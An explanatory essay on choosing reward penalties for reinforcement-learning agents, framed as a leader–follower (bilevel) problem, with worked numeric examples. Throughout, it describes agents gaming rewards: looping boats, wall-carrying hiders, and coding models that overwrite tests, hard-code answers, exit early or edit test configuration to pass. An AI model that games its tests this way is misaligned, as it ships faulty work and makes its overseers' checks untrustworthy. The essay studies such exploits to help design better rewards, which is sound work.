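# Choosing rewards and penalties for an agent that will optimize against them

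## Penalties and the agent that optimizes against them

In reinforcement learning, a designer gives an agent a numerical reward, and the agent searches, by trial and error or by planning, for the behaviour that earns the most reward. The reward usually stands in for something the designer cares about that is harder to measure, and agents often find ways to earn it that the designer would reject. One common repair is to add a penalty. The designer picks a measurable sign of the unwanted behaviour and subtracts from the reward whenever that sign appears. The agent then optimizes the reward minus the penalty, so evaluating a penalty requires working out what the agent will do under it.

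Economists encountered this problem long before computer scientists did. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare a reward function to a contract. A principal, such as an employer, sets terms and backs them with payments or punishments, and the other party does whatever serves it best under those terms. Contracts almost never cover every circumstance, so in some cases the terms differ from what the principal wants.

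### The terms

The designer of a household robot wants everything in the house to be where it belongs. *True utility*, written U, measures what the designer actually values, so it is high when the cups are in the cupboard and low when they are broken or lost. No sensor measures U, so the designer gives the robot a *proxy reward*, an objective that stands in for true utility, such as one point for every object that disappears from a camera's view of the room. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes about surprising machine behaviour, mentions nearly the same case, in which a robot that minimizes visible clutter may hide things in the wrong cabinets and under tables.

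A *penalty* is an amount the designer subtracts from the proxy reward when the agent's behaviour shows a chosen feature. For example, the designer of the robot might subtract two points for each object it pushes under a table. The feature has to be something a machine can count, and it is only a sign of what the designer objects to.

A *policy* is a rule that says which action the agent takes in each situation, for instance "if the battery is low, drive to the charger; otherwise pick up the nearest object". A *Markov decision process* is the usual mathematical description of the world in which a policy operates. It lists the possible states (where the robot stands, how full the battery is, where the objects lie), the actions available in each state, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and the reward for each step. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next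 state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there.

A *best response* is a policy that maximizes the reward the designer has set, penalties included. For the robot with the camera and no penalty, the best response may well be to sweep everything under the sofa, which is quicker than carrying cups to the kitchen. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) builds its model from the same components and treats a very capable agent as one that knows its environment and picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. Real agents often fall short of that, but it is the natural starting point.

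### Why designers add penalties

If the designer could give the agent the true utility, there would be nothing to penalize. But Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call errors in specifying rewards "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable", and they give several reasons for them. Designers fail to think of every circumstance, decide that covering the remaining ones would take too much work, or want something that no known technique can turn into a workable reward.

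Sometimes the true goal is easy to state but useless as a reward. In the dungeon game NetHack, a player wins by fetching an amulet from the bottom of a maze and returning to the surface, which happens so rarely that an agent rewarded only for winning learns nothing. Researchers use the game's score instead. Dharna and colleagues recount that in a 2021 competition, many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels to kill monsters and made no progress towards the amulet. The best-known case they describe is a boat-racing game in which the agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing. It circled there indefinitely, on fire and colliding with other boats, and scored on average 20 percent more than human players without finishing the race.

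A designer who sees an agent exploit its reward can rewrite the reward or rebuild the environment. Adding a penalty is often easier, because it leaves the rest of the objective alone and needs only a detector for the unwanted behaviour. The primer *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a drone that earns reward for covering users and hovers near them while its battery drains to a dangerous level. The obvious remedy is to penalize battery use. In a hide-and-seek experiment that Dharna and colleagues retell, the hiders discovered that the playground had no edge, picked up a wall and ran away behind it forever. The experimenters put up boundary walls and subtracted reward from any agent in proportion to how far it strayed outside them.

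Other penalties guard against problems that nobody has seen yet. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes a proposal to heavily penalize any action that makes the world very different from how it would have been without the agent. This penalty is meant to protect things the designer values but left out of the objective.

### The nearest unblocked strategy

When a penalty deters an agent from its favourite exploit, the agent takes whichever option now scores best, whether or not the designer intended it. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, names this pattern. If a penalty covers the option X that the agent would have chosen, its next choice may be a very similar option X′ that escapes the penalty. In the entry's example, an AI whose goal is human happiness plans to administer heroin. The programmers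 subtract 100 points for that, and the AI soon plans to administer cocaine. A forum post, *nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, gives a household example in which a cleaning robot knocks over a white vase, its programmers forbid it to break white vases, and it breaks a blue one.

"Nearest" can mislead here, because the agent chooses options for their score, not for their similarity to the exploit. The exploit scored highest because it had certain properties, such as being an easy route to the reward, and options that share those properties will tend to score well too. Penalizing the exploit does not change their scores.

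Arbital names three conditions under which this should happen. First, the agent has to choose by consequences, or run some other search that can arrive at X′ for the same reason it arrived at X. Second, the domain has to be too rich for the designer to describe all the neighbours of X correctly. A rule against the centre square works in noughts and crosses because anyone can check that no other square plays the same part, but nobody can run that check over all possible chemicals. Third, the designer must lack an exact test for what is good. Chess is rich, but the definition of checkmate gives a chess program such a test, so its programmers do not have to keep excluding bad kinds of win.

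Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) provide some direct evidence for the mechanism in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*. They trained a language model to write programs and rewarded it for passing an incomplete set of tests with three known loopholes. A program could return an object that claims to equal anything, exit early, or tamper with a file that configures the tests. Once the model was cheating on about 40 percent of its answers, the researchers made copies of it, closed two of the three loopholes for each copy without informing the model, and continued training. Sixty steps later, the open loophole accounted for 85 to 91 percent of the cheating in each copy, and the model used it in roughly half to three fifths of its answers. Closing a loophole isn't quite the same as penalizing its use, but it resembles a penalty so large that using the loophole never increases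 the reward. The result comes from one coding model, and because cheating was already rising when the copies were made, it shows only that the cheating shifted to the loophole left open.

Older cases look similar. According to *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), researchers trying to evolve virtual creatures that jump found "another cheat" when they watched the creatures, which somersaulted without jumping. A reader's comment under *nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* quotes the computer scientist Douglas Lenat on Eurisko, his program for designing fleets in a naval wargame. The organizers changed the rules to stop one of its tactics, but Lenat thought the changes opened more loopholes than they closed. One new loophole let a damaged ship sink itself so that it wouldn't slow the fleet.

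Some readers doubt that the problem is serious. A commenter on the Arbital entry doubts that anyone will ever build a system to maximize something subject to an ad hoc penalty, because the approach "looks totally doomed". That may be right about superhuman systems, but the hide-and-seek researchers did add such a penalty, and many others do too. Another reader points out that a child whose grandfather scolds him over a white vase does not conclude that blue vases are exempt, and asks why a capable machine would. I think the answer depends on how the penalty enters the agent's decisions.

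An agent that treats a penalty as evidence about what people want can generalize from one vase to all vases, and the forum post proposes training agents to do this. But an agent that maximizes a formula with a term only for white vases has no reason to spare blue ones. Simple fixes also work sometimes. Dharna and colleagues report that an agent playing Pokémon, rewarded for seeing new screens, stood watching animated flowers and water. After its programmer raised the threshold for novelty, it explored the map.

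### A worked example

A small example with invented numbers shows the effect exactly. A coding agent earns proxy reward when its program passes the tests. The designer suspects it of tampering and penalizes edits to the test files. The agent can rewrite all the tests (exploit A), or alter two of them and hard-code the answers to the rest (exploit B). Exploit B is harder to notice, so faulty software goes into use and the designer ends up worse off than under A. The agent can also do honest work, which includes one legitimate correction to a test, or do nothing.

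| Action | Proxy reward | Penalized feature | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit A | 12 | 5 | −5 |
| Exploit B | 9 | 2 | −8 |
| Honest work H | 7 | 1 | 6 |
| Nothing N | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent maximizes the proxy reward minus λ times the feature, where λ (lambda) is the strength of the penalty, here the points lost per edit. With λ at 0 it picks A for 12 points. Each unit of λ then costs A 5 points, B 2 points and H 1 point, and costs N nothing, so A loses ground fastest. A and B draw level when 12 − 5λ = 9 − 2λ, which gives λ = 1; both score 7 there, and honest work scores only 6. B and H draw level when 9 − 2λ = 7 − λ, at λ = 2, with 5 points each. Honest work stops paying when 7 − λ reaches 0, at λ = 7. (At exactly 1, 2 and 7 two actions tie, and the prediction depends on how the agent breaks the tie.)

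| Penalty strength λ | Agent picks | Feature | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | A | 5 | −5 |
| 1 to 2 | B | 2 | −8 |
| 2 to 7 | H | 1 | 6 |
| Above 7 | N | 0 | 0 |

If the designer sets λ at 1.5, A scores 4.5, H scores 5.5 and B scores 6. The agent stops rewriting the tests wholesale and chooses B, which reduces the number of edits from five to two but lowers true utility from −5 to −8. A moderate penalty can therefore be worse than no penalty. Doubling it to 3 would have led the agent to do honest work, while a penalty of 8 would have deterred it from making even the single legitimate edit.

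The designer also cannot judge a penalty only by whether it stops the behaviour it targets. Every λ above 1 eliminates exploit A, yet the resulting true utility may be −8, 6 or 0. If B were removed from the table, A and H would draw level at λ = 1.25, and the harmful penalty of 1.5 would instead lead to honest work. The difference of 14 points in true utility comes entirely from B, which the agent never takes when there is no penalty and which the designer may therefore never have seen.

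Watching the penalized feature does not help either, because if the agent really maximizes, a stronger penalty can never increase the feature. Say the agent picks x under a weak penalty and y under a stronger one. Then x scores at least as well as y under the weak penalty, and y scores at least as well as x under the stronger one. The proxy rewards are the same in both cases, so strengthening the penalty must have lowered x's score by at least as much as y's, which means that x has at least as much of the feature. The count of edits will therefore fall or stay the same whatever happens to true utility. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends logging the real measures of the task separately from the training reward, and this is a good reason to do it.

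How often penalties backfire in practice is a separate question, and none of the experiments above shows a penalty leaving true utility lower than it would have been without one. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) presents an arithmetic task in which a language model can either solve the problem or cheat by editing the files that contain the problem and its test. The paper explores reward penalties among other remedies, in a setting unusually favorable to them because the researchers can check exactly whether an answer is right. A detector for one kind of edit would work less well. When one of the models cheated, it almost always overwrote the test. Another left the test file alone and changed the target number in the problem, so a penalty on edits to the test file would have caught the first model but missed the second.

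Any λ between 2 and 7 produces honest work in the table, and this best range is easy to find because the table lists every action with its true utility. Marklund and colleagues observe that a designer can typically patch a reward to rule out any particular failure once somebody has identified it, but that there are too many possible failures to list and exclude in advance. A designer usually knows the exploit that has just turned up but little about what the agent would do instead. Which penalty is best, then, once we count the agent's response as part of its effect?

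## The designer moves first and the agent responds

The best penalty is the one whose best response has the highest true utility. To make this exact, let R be the set of rewards that the designer is able to set, and let V(π; r) be the total reward that a policy π earns on average under the reward r. The designer's problem is then:

*Choose r from R to maximize U(π), where π is a policy that maximizes V(π; r).*

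The designer's maximization over rewards contains the agent's maximization over policies, so this is a two-level, or *bilevel*, problem. The agent solves the inner maximization for whatever reward it has. In the coding example, R contains one reward for each penalty strength λ, so the designer chooses only λ.

### Leader and follower

The economist Heinrich von Stackelberg analysed this order of moves in a 1934 German book, translated as *Market Structure and Equilibrium* (2011). He started from Antoine Augustin Cournot's 1838 model, in which two firms make the same product and choose their outputs simultaneously, and the price falls as their joint output rises. In Stackelberg's version, one firm (the leader) chooses first, knowing how the other (the follower) will react.

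Salas (2025), in *Introduction to Bilevel Optimization*, derives the profits in both versions. Suppose each firm's profit per unit is 12 minus the two firms' total output. Cournot's firms then each produce 4 units and earn 16. A leader can foresee that the follower will respond to an output of q by producing (12 − q)/2, so it produces 6. The follower then produces 3 instead of 4, and the leader earns 18 while the follower earns 9.

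The leader gets this advantage only if it cannot change its output later. Once the follower has settled on 3 units, the leader would do better to produce 4.5, earning 20.25. A follower that expected this would not cut back to 3, and the only outputs that neither firm would want to change are Cournot's 4 and 4. *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* (2016) therefore defines a leader's commitment as irrevocable and assumes that the follower observes it before choosing.

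The coding agent's designer also needs to commit to a penalty if enforcing it reduces the designer's payoff. Suppose enforcement takes away 0.1 points per unit of λ, perhaps because heavier penalties call for more careful checks for false alarms. A designer who commits to λ = 3 gets honest work, worth 6, and loses 0.3 to enforcement, which leaves 5.7. If the designer and agent chose simultaneously, the designer would avoid that loss by setting λ to 0 whatever the agent did. The agent would then rewrite all the tests, leaving the designer with −5.

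Committing is usually easy in machine learning, because the reward is code that the designer fixes before training starts. But a designer who switches off the detector to save money while the agent is still learning breaks that commitment, and the agent can gradually return to using exploit A.

The general value of commitment is well understood for two players. *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2010) proves that the leader's possible equilibrium payoffs, taken as a set, are at least as high as in the simultaneous game, though most of its conclusions fail with three or more players. Partial commitment is less reliable. *The Limits of Limited Commitment* (Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier, 2022) studies leaders who can promise only to stay within some set of actions. If the available sets divide the range of actions into separate intervals, the leader's payoff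 stays between the Cournot and Stackelberg levels. With other collections of sets, it can fall below the leader's lowest Cournot payoff.

The agent does not need to know that it is playing a game for this framing to apply. Salas points out that a bilevel problem can be read as the leader's problem alone, with the inner problem as the leader's model of how the follower behaves. Curry, Thoma and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Design of Affine Maximizer Mechanisms in Dynamic Settings*, go further and call their leader and follower only "notional". There, one designer tunes the objective of an automated system for allocating goods or tasks, and an algorithm inside that system finds the policy that maximizes the objective. Training an agent on a designed reward fits this description well.

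### Constraints and hidden actions

Penalty design differs from ordinary constrained optimization because the designer sets the limit but the agent chooses the action. Among the coding agent's actions with at most two edits, honest work has the highest true utility. But an agent that maximizes its proxy reward under that limit picks exploit B, which earns 9 points, over honest work, which earns 7. A limit of one edit would produce honest work, but the designer can discover this only by working out which action maximizes the agent's proxy reward under that limit.

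In an ordinary maximization, a new option can never hurt, because the person choosing can ignore it. In a two-level problem, a new option for the agent can hurt the designer, because the agent decides whether to use it. If the coding agent discovered a way to earn 20 points without editing any tests, no value of λ would deter it, even if the method made the software worse.

Since the 1970s, economists have studied a closely related principal-agent problem, in which the principal usually cannot see what the agent does. An employer, for example, sees whether sales rose but not how hard the salesperson worked, so pay has to depend on sales, which are partly luck. The agent may also have private information. *Learning to Lead* (Wu, Zhong and Yang, 2025) studies an especially difficult version, in which the principal sees only her own rewards and the agent's reports about himself, which may be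 false. *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) notes that in reward design, by contrast, the designer typically knows the agent's situation and can see what it does.

That contrast is less clear in practice, because part of what the coding agent does is hidden from its designer. A detector that counts edits cannot distinguish a legitimate correction from tampering. The two-level problem can represent this by restricting R to rewards that the designer can compute from its measurements. If the designer could recognize exploit B, R would include a reward that penalizes B directly, and the designer would not need to count edits.

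### When the problem is easy

If R contains U and the agent is a perfect optimizer, the designer can trivially solve the problem by setting r = U. Every best response then has the highest true utility of any policy, so no other reward can do better. Ties don't matter, because policies that tie under U are equally good for the designer.

The designer can do this well without including U in R. At λ = 3, the coding agent scores 4 for honest work, 3 for exploit B, 0 for doing nothing and −3 for exploit A. This reward ranks B second, although B has the lowest true utility of the four. The mistake does no harm with a perfect optimizer, which always chooses the highest-scoring option, honest work. A bounded agent, whose planning or learning is too limited to find the best response reliably, might well choose B.

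Designers often cannot write U down, for the reasons Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give, but they may still be able to judge a particular result. For example, an engineer who inspects the software produced by exploit B can see that it is faulty. Solving the outer problem requires only such judgements, but it requires them for every policy that some allowed reward would induce, including policies nobody has seen yet.

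Limited incentives are a problem even when the designer knows U exactly. Suppose the coding agent's designer cannot raise the penalty λ above 1.5. No allowed penalty then gets the agent to work honestly. The designer does best with a penalty below 1, where the agent uses exploit A and the true utility is −5. Without enforcement costs, a penalty of zero does equally well.

In other cases the agent already has a reward of its own, which the designer can add to but not replace. Ben-Porat, Mansour and colleagues (2024), in *Principal-Agent Reward Shaping in MDPs*, give the example of a navigation app. Its users want the fastest route, but the company might like them to explore rarely used roads or pass near a paying advertiser. It can offer coupons to encourage this. Wu, Ma and colleagues use the example of a network defender who sets up fake computers to lure an attacker away from real ones.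 To make such an agent maximize U, the designer would have to add U minus the agent's own reward. That amount may exceed the designer's budget, or be negative when the designer can only give bonuses.

### Ties

At λ = 2, exploit B and honest work tie, and the problem as stated does not determine which one the designer gets. *Optimistic* tie-breaking assumes that the agent picks the tied policy that is best for the designer, so the penalty is worth 6. *Pessimistic* tie-breaking assumes that the agent picks the worst one, so the penalty is worth −8. *A true single-level reformulation for pessimistic bilevel optimization* (Stein and Zemkoho, 2026) describes these as the extremes of full cooperation and no cooperation, and mentions models that take a weighted average of the two. With equal weights, λ = 2 would be worth −1.

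If enforcement is free, the designer can ignore the tie, because every λ strictly between 2 and 7 yields 6 for certain. With the enforcement cost of 0.1λ, the designer wants the weakest penalty that still produces honest work, so the designer lowers λ toward the tie at 2.

| Penalty strength λ | Optimistic value after cost | Pessimistic value after cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | −8.19 | −8.19 |
| 2 | 5.8 | −8.2 |
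| 2.01 | 5.799 | 5.799 |
| 2.1 | 5.79 | 5.79 |
| 3 | 5.7 | 5.7 |

An optimistic designer chooses λ = 2 and expects 5.8, but a pessimistic designer has no best choice. For any penalty slightly above 2, a penalty halfway between it and 2 is better, because it also produces honest work and reduces the designer's value by less. But at exactly 2, the value falls to −8.2. The pessimistic values have a *supremum* of 5.8, meaning that they get arbitrarily close to 5.8 and never exceed it, but no penalty reaches it.

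Salas gives an even smaller example. The leader picks a number x and wants |x| + y to be low, while the follower picks y between 0 and 1 and wants xy to be high. The follower chooses 0 when x is negative and 1 when x is positive, and at x = 0 every y is equally good for it. An optimistic leader picks x = 0 and achieves 0. A pessimistic leader can get as close to 0 as it likes with small negative numbers but never reach it, because at x = 0 it has to expect 1. *A Review of Bilevel Optimization* (2025) confirms that guaranteeing a pessimistic solution takes stronger assumptions. It also likens the pessimistic problem to one with three levels, because finding the worst of the tied policies is a further optimization.

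The missing optimum hardly matters for the coding agent. The designer can set λ to 2.1 and lose 0.01 points compared with the supremum. Honest work then scores 4.9 and exploit B scores 4.8, so the agent prefers honest work. Ben-Porat and colleagues, who assume optimistic tie-breaking, use the same remedy. They prove that if the agent can never return to an earlier state, an arbitrarily small extra bonus can turn the tied policy that the designer prefers into the agent's only best response.

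Breaking ties requires spare budget. In a grid example by Wu, Ma and colleagues, the agent can walk to a goal worth 3 or a goal worth 2. The designer gains 1 if the agent passes a certain square on the way to the second goal, and can place a bonus of at most 1 on that square. The full bonus makes both routes worth 3 to the agent. The optimistic value is 1, but the pessimistic value is 0 for every allowed bonus, because the designer has no budget left to break the tie. The paper shows that a solution immune to ties exists whenever the designer can reach the optimistic optimum without using the whole budget.

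The designer sometimes cannot make the agent's best response unique, but a tie is a problem only when the tied policies differ in true utility. When Wu, Ma and colleagues remove an obstacle from the grid, each route is matched by another that collects exactly the same rewards, so no bonus can make the agent prefer one to the other. This tie is harmless because the designer gains the same from both routes.

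### Why the designer's value jumps

Raising the penalty λ slightly past 2 makes the agent switch from exploit B to honest work, which raises the designer's true utility by 14 points, from −8 to 6. The agent's own score changes continuously. It is the largest of 12 − 5λ, 9 − 2λ, 7 − λ and 0, which are four straight lines in λ, and when one line overtakes another the two are equal. The agent is therefore indifferent between exploit B and honest work at the point where it switches.

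Between switches, changing the penalty does not change true utility. A designer who raises λ from 1.2 to 1.4 and then to 1.6 sees the same two edits and the same faulty software each time, with nothing to indicate that honest work begins at 2. A good penalty is therefore hard to find by small adjustments.

The same thing happens in any Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions. Such a process always has at least one optimal policy that is *deterministic*, meaning it takes a definite action in each state. As the reward changes, an optimal agent can keep the same deterministic policy until another becomes better. Curry and colleagues observe that the best policy, and with it the designer's loss, is therefore not continuous in the numbers the designer controls. Ben-Porat and colleagues illustrate the jump with a choice between two actions. The first gives the agent 1 and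 the designer 0, and the second gives the agent 0 and the designer 1. A bonus of 0.999 on the second action changes nothing, while a bonus of 1 creates a tie and raises the designer's value from 0 to 1, assuming, as they do, that the agent breaks ties in the designer's favor.

Averaging over many different agents can remove the jump. Curry and colleagues consider a designer who knows only the probability distribution of the rewards in the inner problem. They prove that for a class of losses that includes lost revenue, the *expected* loss is differentiable almost everywhere. In the coding example, suppose exploit B is worth a different amount to each agent, spread evenly between 8.5 and 9.5 points. Each agent still switches abruptly from B to honest work, but the penalties at which they switch are spread evenly between 1.5 and 2.5. Average true utility therefore rises in a straight line from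 −8 at λ = 1.5 to 6 at λ = 2.5.

### What a limited budget can bring about

Ben-Porat and colleagues model this setup as a game. An agent with its own reward moves through a Markov decision process for a fixed number of steps. The designer, whom they call Principal, first attaches bonuses to particular actions in particular states. The bonuses can't be negative, and their sum can't exceed a budget B. Every bonus offered counts toward the budget, whether or not the agent collects it. The agent then picks the policy that maximizes its own reward plus the bonuses.

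In their first example the agent goes left or right twice, nothing is random, and the budget is 1. The paths that matter are these:

| Path | Agent's own reward | Designer's value | Total bonus needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, then right | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Left, then left | 7 | 3.5 | 1 |
| Right, then right | 6 | 5 | 2 |

Without a bonus, the agent goes left and then right, and the designer gets 2. If the designer puts the whole budget on the second left turn, the left-left path rises to 8 points and ties with the agent's original path. The agent breaks the tie in the designer's favour, so the designer gets 3.5. A bonus on the first left turn would not change the agent's choice, because both paths begin with that turn and would each gain a point.

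The designer would prefer the right-right path, which is worth 5 to the designer, but cannot get the agent to take it. One point of bonus can raise the agent's reward for that path from 6 to at most 7, and the agent can always get 8 by ignoring the bonus. The designer can't do better with the fourth path, right and then left, within the budget, so the most the designer can get is 3.5.

Ben-Porat and colleagues call a policy *B-implementable* if bonuses totalling at most B can make it a best response. The left-left path is 1-implementable but not ½-implementable. When nothing is random, a policy is B-implementable exactly when the agent's own reward from it is at most B below what the agent would get from its favourite policy. The designer can implement such a policy by giving a bonus at each step equal to the reward the agent loses by taking that step instead of the one it prefers, calculated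 as if the agent would act in its own interest from then on. These bonuses add up to the difference in the agent's own reward between the two policies.

The test fails when the environment is random, because the designer has to offer bonuses in places the agent may never reach. Suppose the agent is sent at random to one of ten junctions, and turning left at any of them loses it 1 point. A policy of always turning left loses the agent only 1 point on average, but the designer has to offer a 1-point bonus at every junction, for a total of 10. With a smaller budget, the designer must choose which junctions get a bonus. Choices like this make the general problem NP-hard, which roughly means that no known method solves every large case quickly.

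The smallest bonuses that make a policy a best response are its *minimal implementation*. In the example, this is the one-point bonus on the second left turn. With it, the agent earns 7 + 1 = 8, the same as it would without a designer, so the bonus changes the agent's path but leaves it no better off. Ben-Porat and colleagues prove that in tree-shaped problems, where each state has only one predecessor, the agent under a minimal implementation earns the same from every state onwards as it would without a designer.

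Every implementable policy has a minimal implementation. A choice of bonuses works if, with those bonuses, the policy scores at least as well as each alternative. Because ties are allowed, the set of workable bonuses includes its boundary, so some choice achieves the smallest total. A pessimistic designer would need the policy to score strictly better than any alternative with lower true utility. That excludes part of the boundary, so there may be no smallest total, as happened at λ = 2.

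The coding agent's designer could also reward honest work instead of penalizing edits. Exploit A earns 12 points and honest work earns 7, so the minimal implementation would be a bonus of 5. But to award it, the designer would need a detector for honest work. The penalty needs only a count of edits, and it works in this example because both exploits involve more edits than honest work.

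## Patching after the fact and anticipating the response

Choosing the best reward in advance requires knowing what the agent would do under each one. A designer who doesn't know this can watch the agent, change the reward to deal with whatever it does, and watch again. This is common practice. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) examined papers on self-driving cars. The researchers behind eight of them described how they had chosen their rewards, and in all eight cases they had adjusted the reward by hand until the learned driving satisfied them.

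### Two procedures

Let W(r, π) be the designer's payoff when the reward r is in force and the agent follows the policy π, and let π(r) be the agent's best response to r. A patching designer, who last used the reward rₜ, solves this problem:

*Choose the next reward r from R to maximize W(r, π(rₜ)).*

An anticipating designer solves the two-level problem described earlier:

*Choose r from R to maximize W(r, π(r)).*

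The patching designer treats the agent's last behaviour as fixed, while the anticipating designer lets it change with r. The formulas use W because true utility U depends only on what the agent does. If behaviour stayed fixed, U would be the same under every reward, so the patching designer would need some other reason to prefer one, such as the cost of enforcement or a belief that a penalty will simply stop the bad behaviour.

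*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies the same two problems for predictions that change what they predict. For example, a bank that rates a borrower as risky charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. A model is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest average loss when each model is scored on the data it brings about. A model is *performatively stable* if no other model would do better on the data that the current one brings about, so refitting leaves it unchanged. Patching can settle only on a stable model, while anticipation aims for an optimal one, and neither property implies the other.

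Both formulas assume that the agent finishes adapting before the designer moves again. If the designer updates faster than the agents do, the roles can reverse and the agents lead, as Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021) show in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*

### Banning one exploit at a time

In the coding example, a 20-point penalty on one action works as a ban, because no action earns more than 12. Suppose the designer expects a ban to leave the agent doing nothing, which has a true utility of 0. Banning exploit A then appears to raise true utility from −5 to 0, but the agent switches to exploit B. The designer bans B for the same reason, and the agent turns to honest work.

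| Round | Bans in force | Agent picks | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | A | −5 |
| 2 | A | B | −8 |
| 3 | A and B | H | 6 |

A designer who anticipates the agent's response bans both exploits at the start and gets 6 in every round, but has to know about exploit B before the agent uses it.

Patching succeeds here only because the designer keeps the first ban. Once the agent has switched to B, the ban on A seems to serve no purpose, and if maintaining a ban has any downside, the patching formula drops it. The agent then returns to A, the designer swaps the bans again, and true utility alternates between −5 and −8 forever. A designer who keeps only the changes that improve results also fails, because banning A lowers true utility from −5 to −8. This designer would lift the ban and leave the agent using A.

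Patching can also stop too early. Suppose exploit B had a true utility of 1 instead of −8. The designer would expect a ban to yield only 0, and so would leave B alone. The agent would keep using B, and the designer would never find out that banning it would have led the agent to do honest work, worth 6.

With more exploits, the agent works through them from highest reward to lowest, and each one with a higher reward than honest work takes up a round. If there are fifty such exploits, honest work begins in round 51. The agent never uses exploits with a lower reward than honest work.

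The rounds of patching may never end if exploits form a continuum. Suppose there are exploits that score every amount from 7 to 12 points, and honest work still scores 7. Banning a single exploit leaves others that score almost as much. If each ban also removes every exploit that scores up to half a point less, ten bans are enough. But if each ban removes only the upper half of the remaining range, some exploits always remain.

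Game testers have to decide how different two exploits must be to count separately. *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery* (2026) describes a search for ways to beat the computer-controlled goalie in a hockey game. Twenty runs of ordinary training found two scoring strategies. A method that stops rewarding strategies it has already found discovered those two and eight more in two runs of ten rounds each. Two strategies with the same type of shot counted as different only if the shooting positions were at least 2 metres apart. Without a minimum distance, the search could keep returning slight variations of one shot.

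Repeated patching removes the known exploits in some systems, while in others new ones keep appearing. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, trained language models to score well in simulated systems of rules, such as airline ticketing and drug patents. Whenever a model found a loophole, the researchers added a written rule against it. In five of these systems they continued for 100 rounds. The best scores mostly came early, but new loopholes kept accumulating. Many of the added rules addressed the wording of an exploit but not its mechanism, so the model could follow the new rule and keep using much the same exploit. Multiplying the penalties in the scoring by up to 20 delayed the first loophole but had little effect on how many known loopholes the model eventually found. Another language model ran the simulations and judged the results, so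 the exact counts are somewhat uncertain. By contrast, *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) reports that two of the AI benchmarks it examined were free of known exploits within three rounds of patching.

Patching can help even if some exploits always remain. In *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a language model write grading rubrics for open-ended tasks. An adversary then wrote answers that were as useless as possible but scored well, and the model revised the rubric. They adopted a revision only if it reduced the exploit's scoring lead over an honest answer, and they stopped after two rounds even if the adversary could still win. When they added this adversary to a training method that already revised its tasks and rubrics, the smaller of their two trained models scored 2.7 points higher on a medical benchmark.

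### A score that agents can game

When the designer can adjust a reward gradually, rather than only choose whether to ban an exploit, patching can settle close to the optimum without reaching it. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) analyses a designer who wants to estimate some quality of each agent, such as how relevant a website is to a search. The designer sees only a metric that the agent can inflate, and gives it a weight w in the agent's score. A higher weight leads agents to inflate the metric more, and some are better at this than others.

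In the simplest version, the metric equals true quality plus w times the agent's gaming ability. Quality and gaming ability each have a variance of 1 and are unrelated, and a constant in the score corrects for averages. If the designer chooses w using data that agents produced under an earlier weight w′, the average squared error of the score is:

*loss = (1 − w)² + w²w′²*

The first term is the loss from giving true quality too little weight, and the second is the loss from rewarding gaming ability. A patching designer treats w′ as fixed and picks w = 1/(1 + w′²). An anticipating designer knows that w′ will come to equal w, so they minimize (1 − w)² + w⁴.

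Suppose the designer first collects data while nothing depends on the metric, so w′ = 0. The metric then matches true quality exactly, and the designer gives it a weight of 1. The table shows the rounds that follow. The weights 1, 0.68 and 0.59 come from Frankel and Kartik, while the losses and the intermediate rounds are calculated from the formula.

| Round | Weight w | Loss the designer expects | Loss after agents respond |
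|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.313 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.450 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 0.390 | 0.291 |
| 5 | 0.73 | 0.271 | 0.356 |
| Patching settles | 0.68 | 0.318 | 0.318 |
| Anticipating | 0.59 | 0.289 | 0.289 |

Ignoring gaming in round 1 gives a loss of 1, the same as ignoring the metric (w = 0). With patching, the loss settles at 0.318, about 10 percent above the optimum. Round 4 comes very close to the optimum by accident, but the designer then moves away from it because a weight of 0.73 looks better on that round's data.

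The designer should set the weight slightly below the stable value of 0.68. Lowering it by 0.01 makes the score fit the existing data worse, which adds only about 0.00015 to the loss because 0.68 was the best fit and the loss is nearly flat there. The lower weight also reduces gaming, which cuts the loss by about 0.006. Frankel and Kartik prove that the optimal weight in their model is always below any positive stable weight.

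A designer who holds back must commit to the lower weight. Once agents have adapted to a weight of 0.59, the designer can expect refitting to 0.74 to cut the loss from 0.289 to 0.258, but the loss rises to 0.370 after agents respond to the new weight. Frankel and Kartik show that stable weights correspond to equilibria of the game in which designer and agents choose simultaneously, so a designer who patches gives up the leader's advantage described earlier. In a competitive market, one designer may be unable to gain that advantage at all. A bank that underuses credit scores makes worse loans than its rivals, and borrowers keep gaming the scores because other lenders still use them.

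These results depend on agents differing in how well they can game the metric. If all agents were equally good at it, they would inflate the metric by the same amount, and the designer could subtract that amount. The conclusion can reverse if the designer values gaming ability enough. A college, for example, might want students who are good at preparing for tests.

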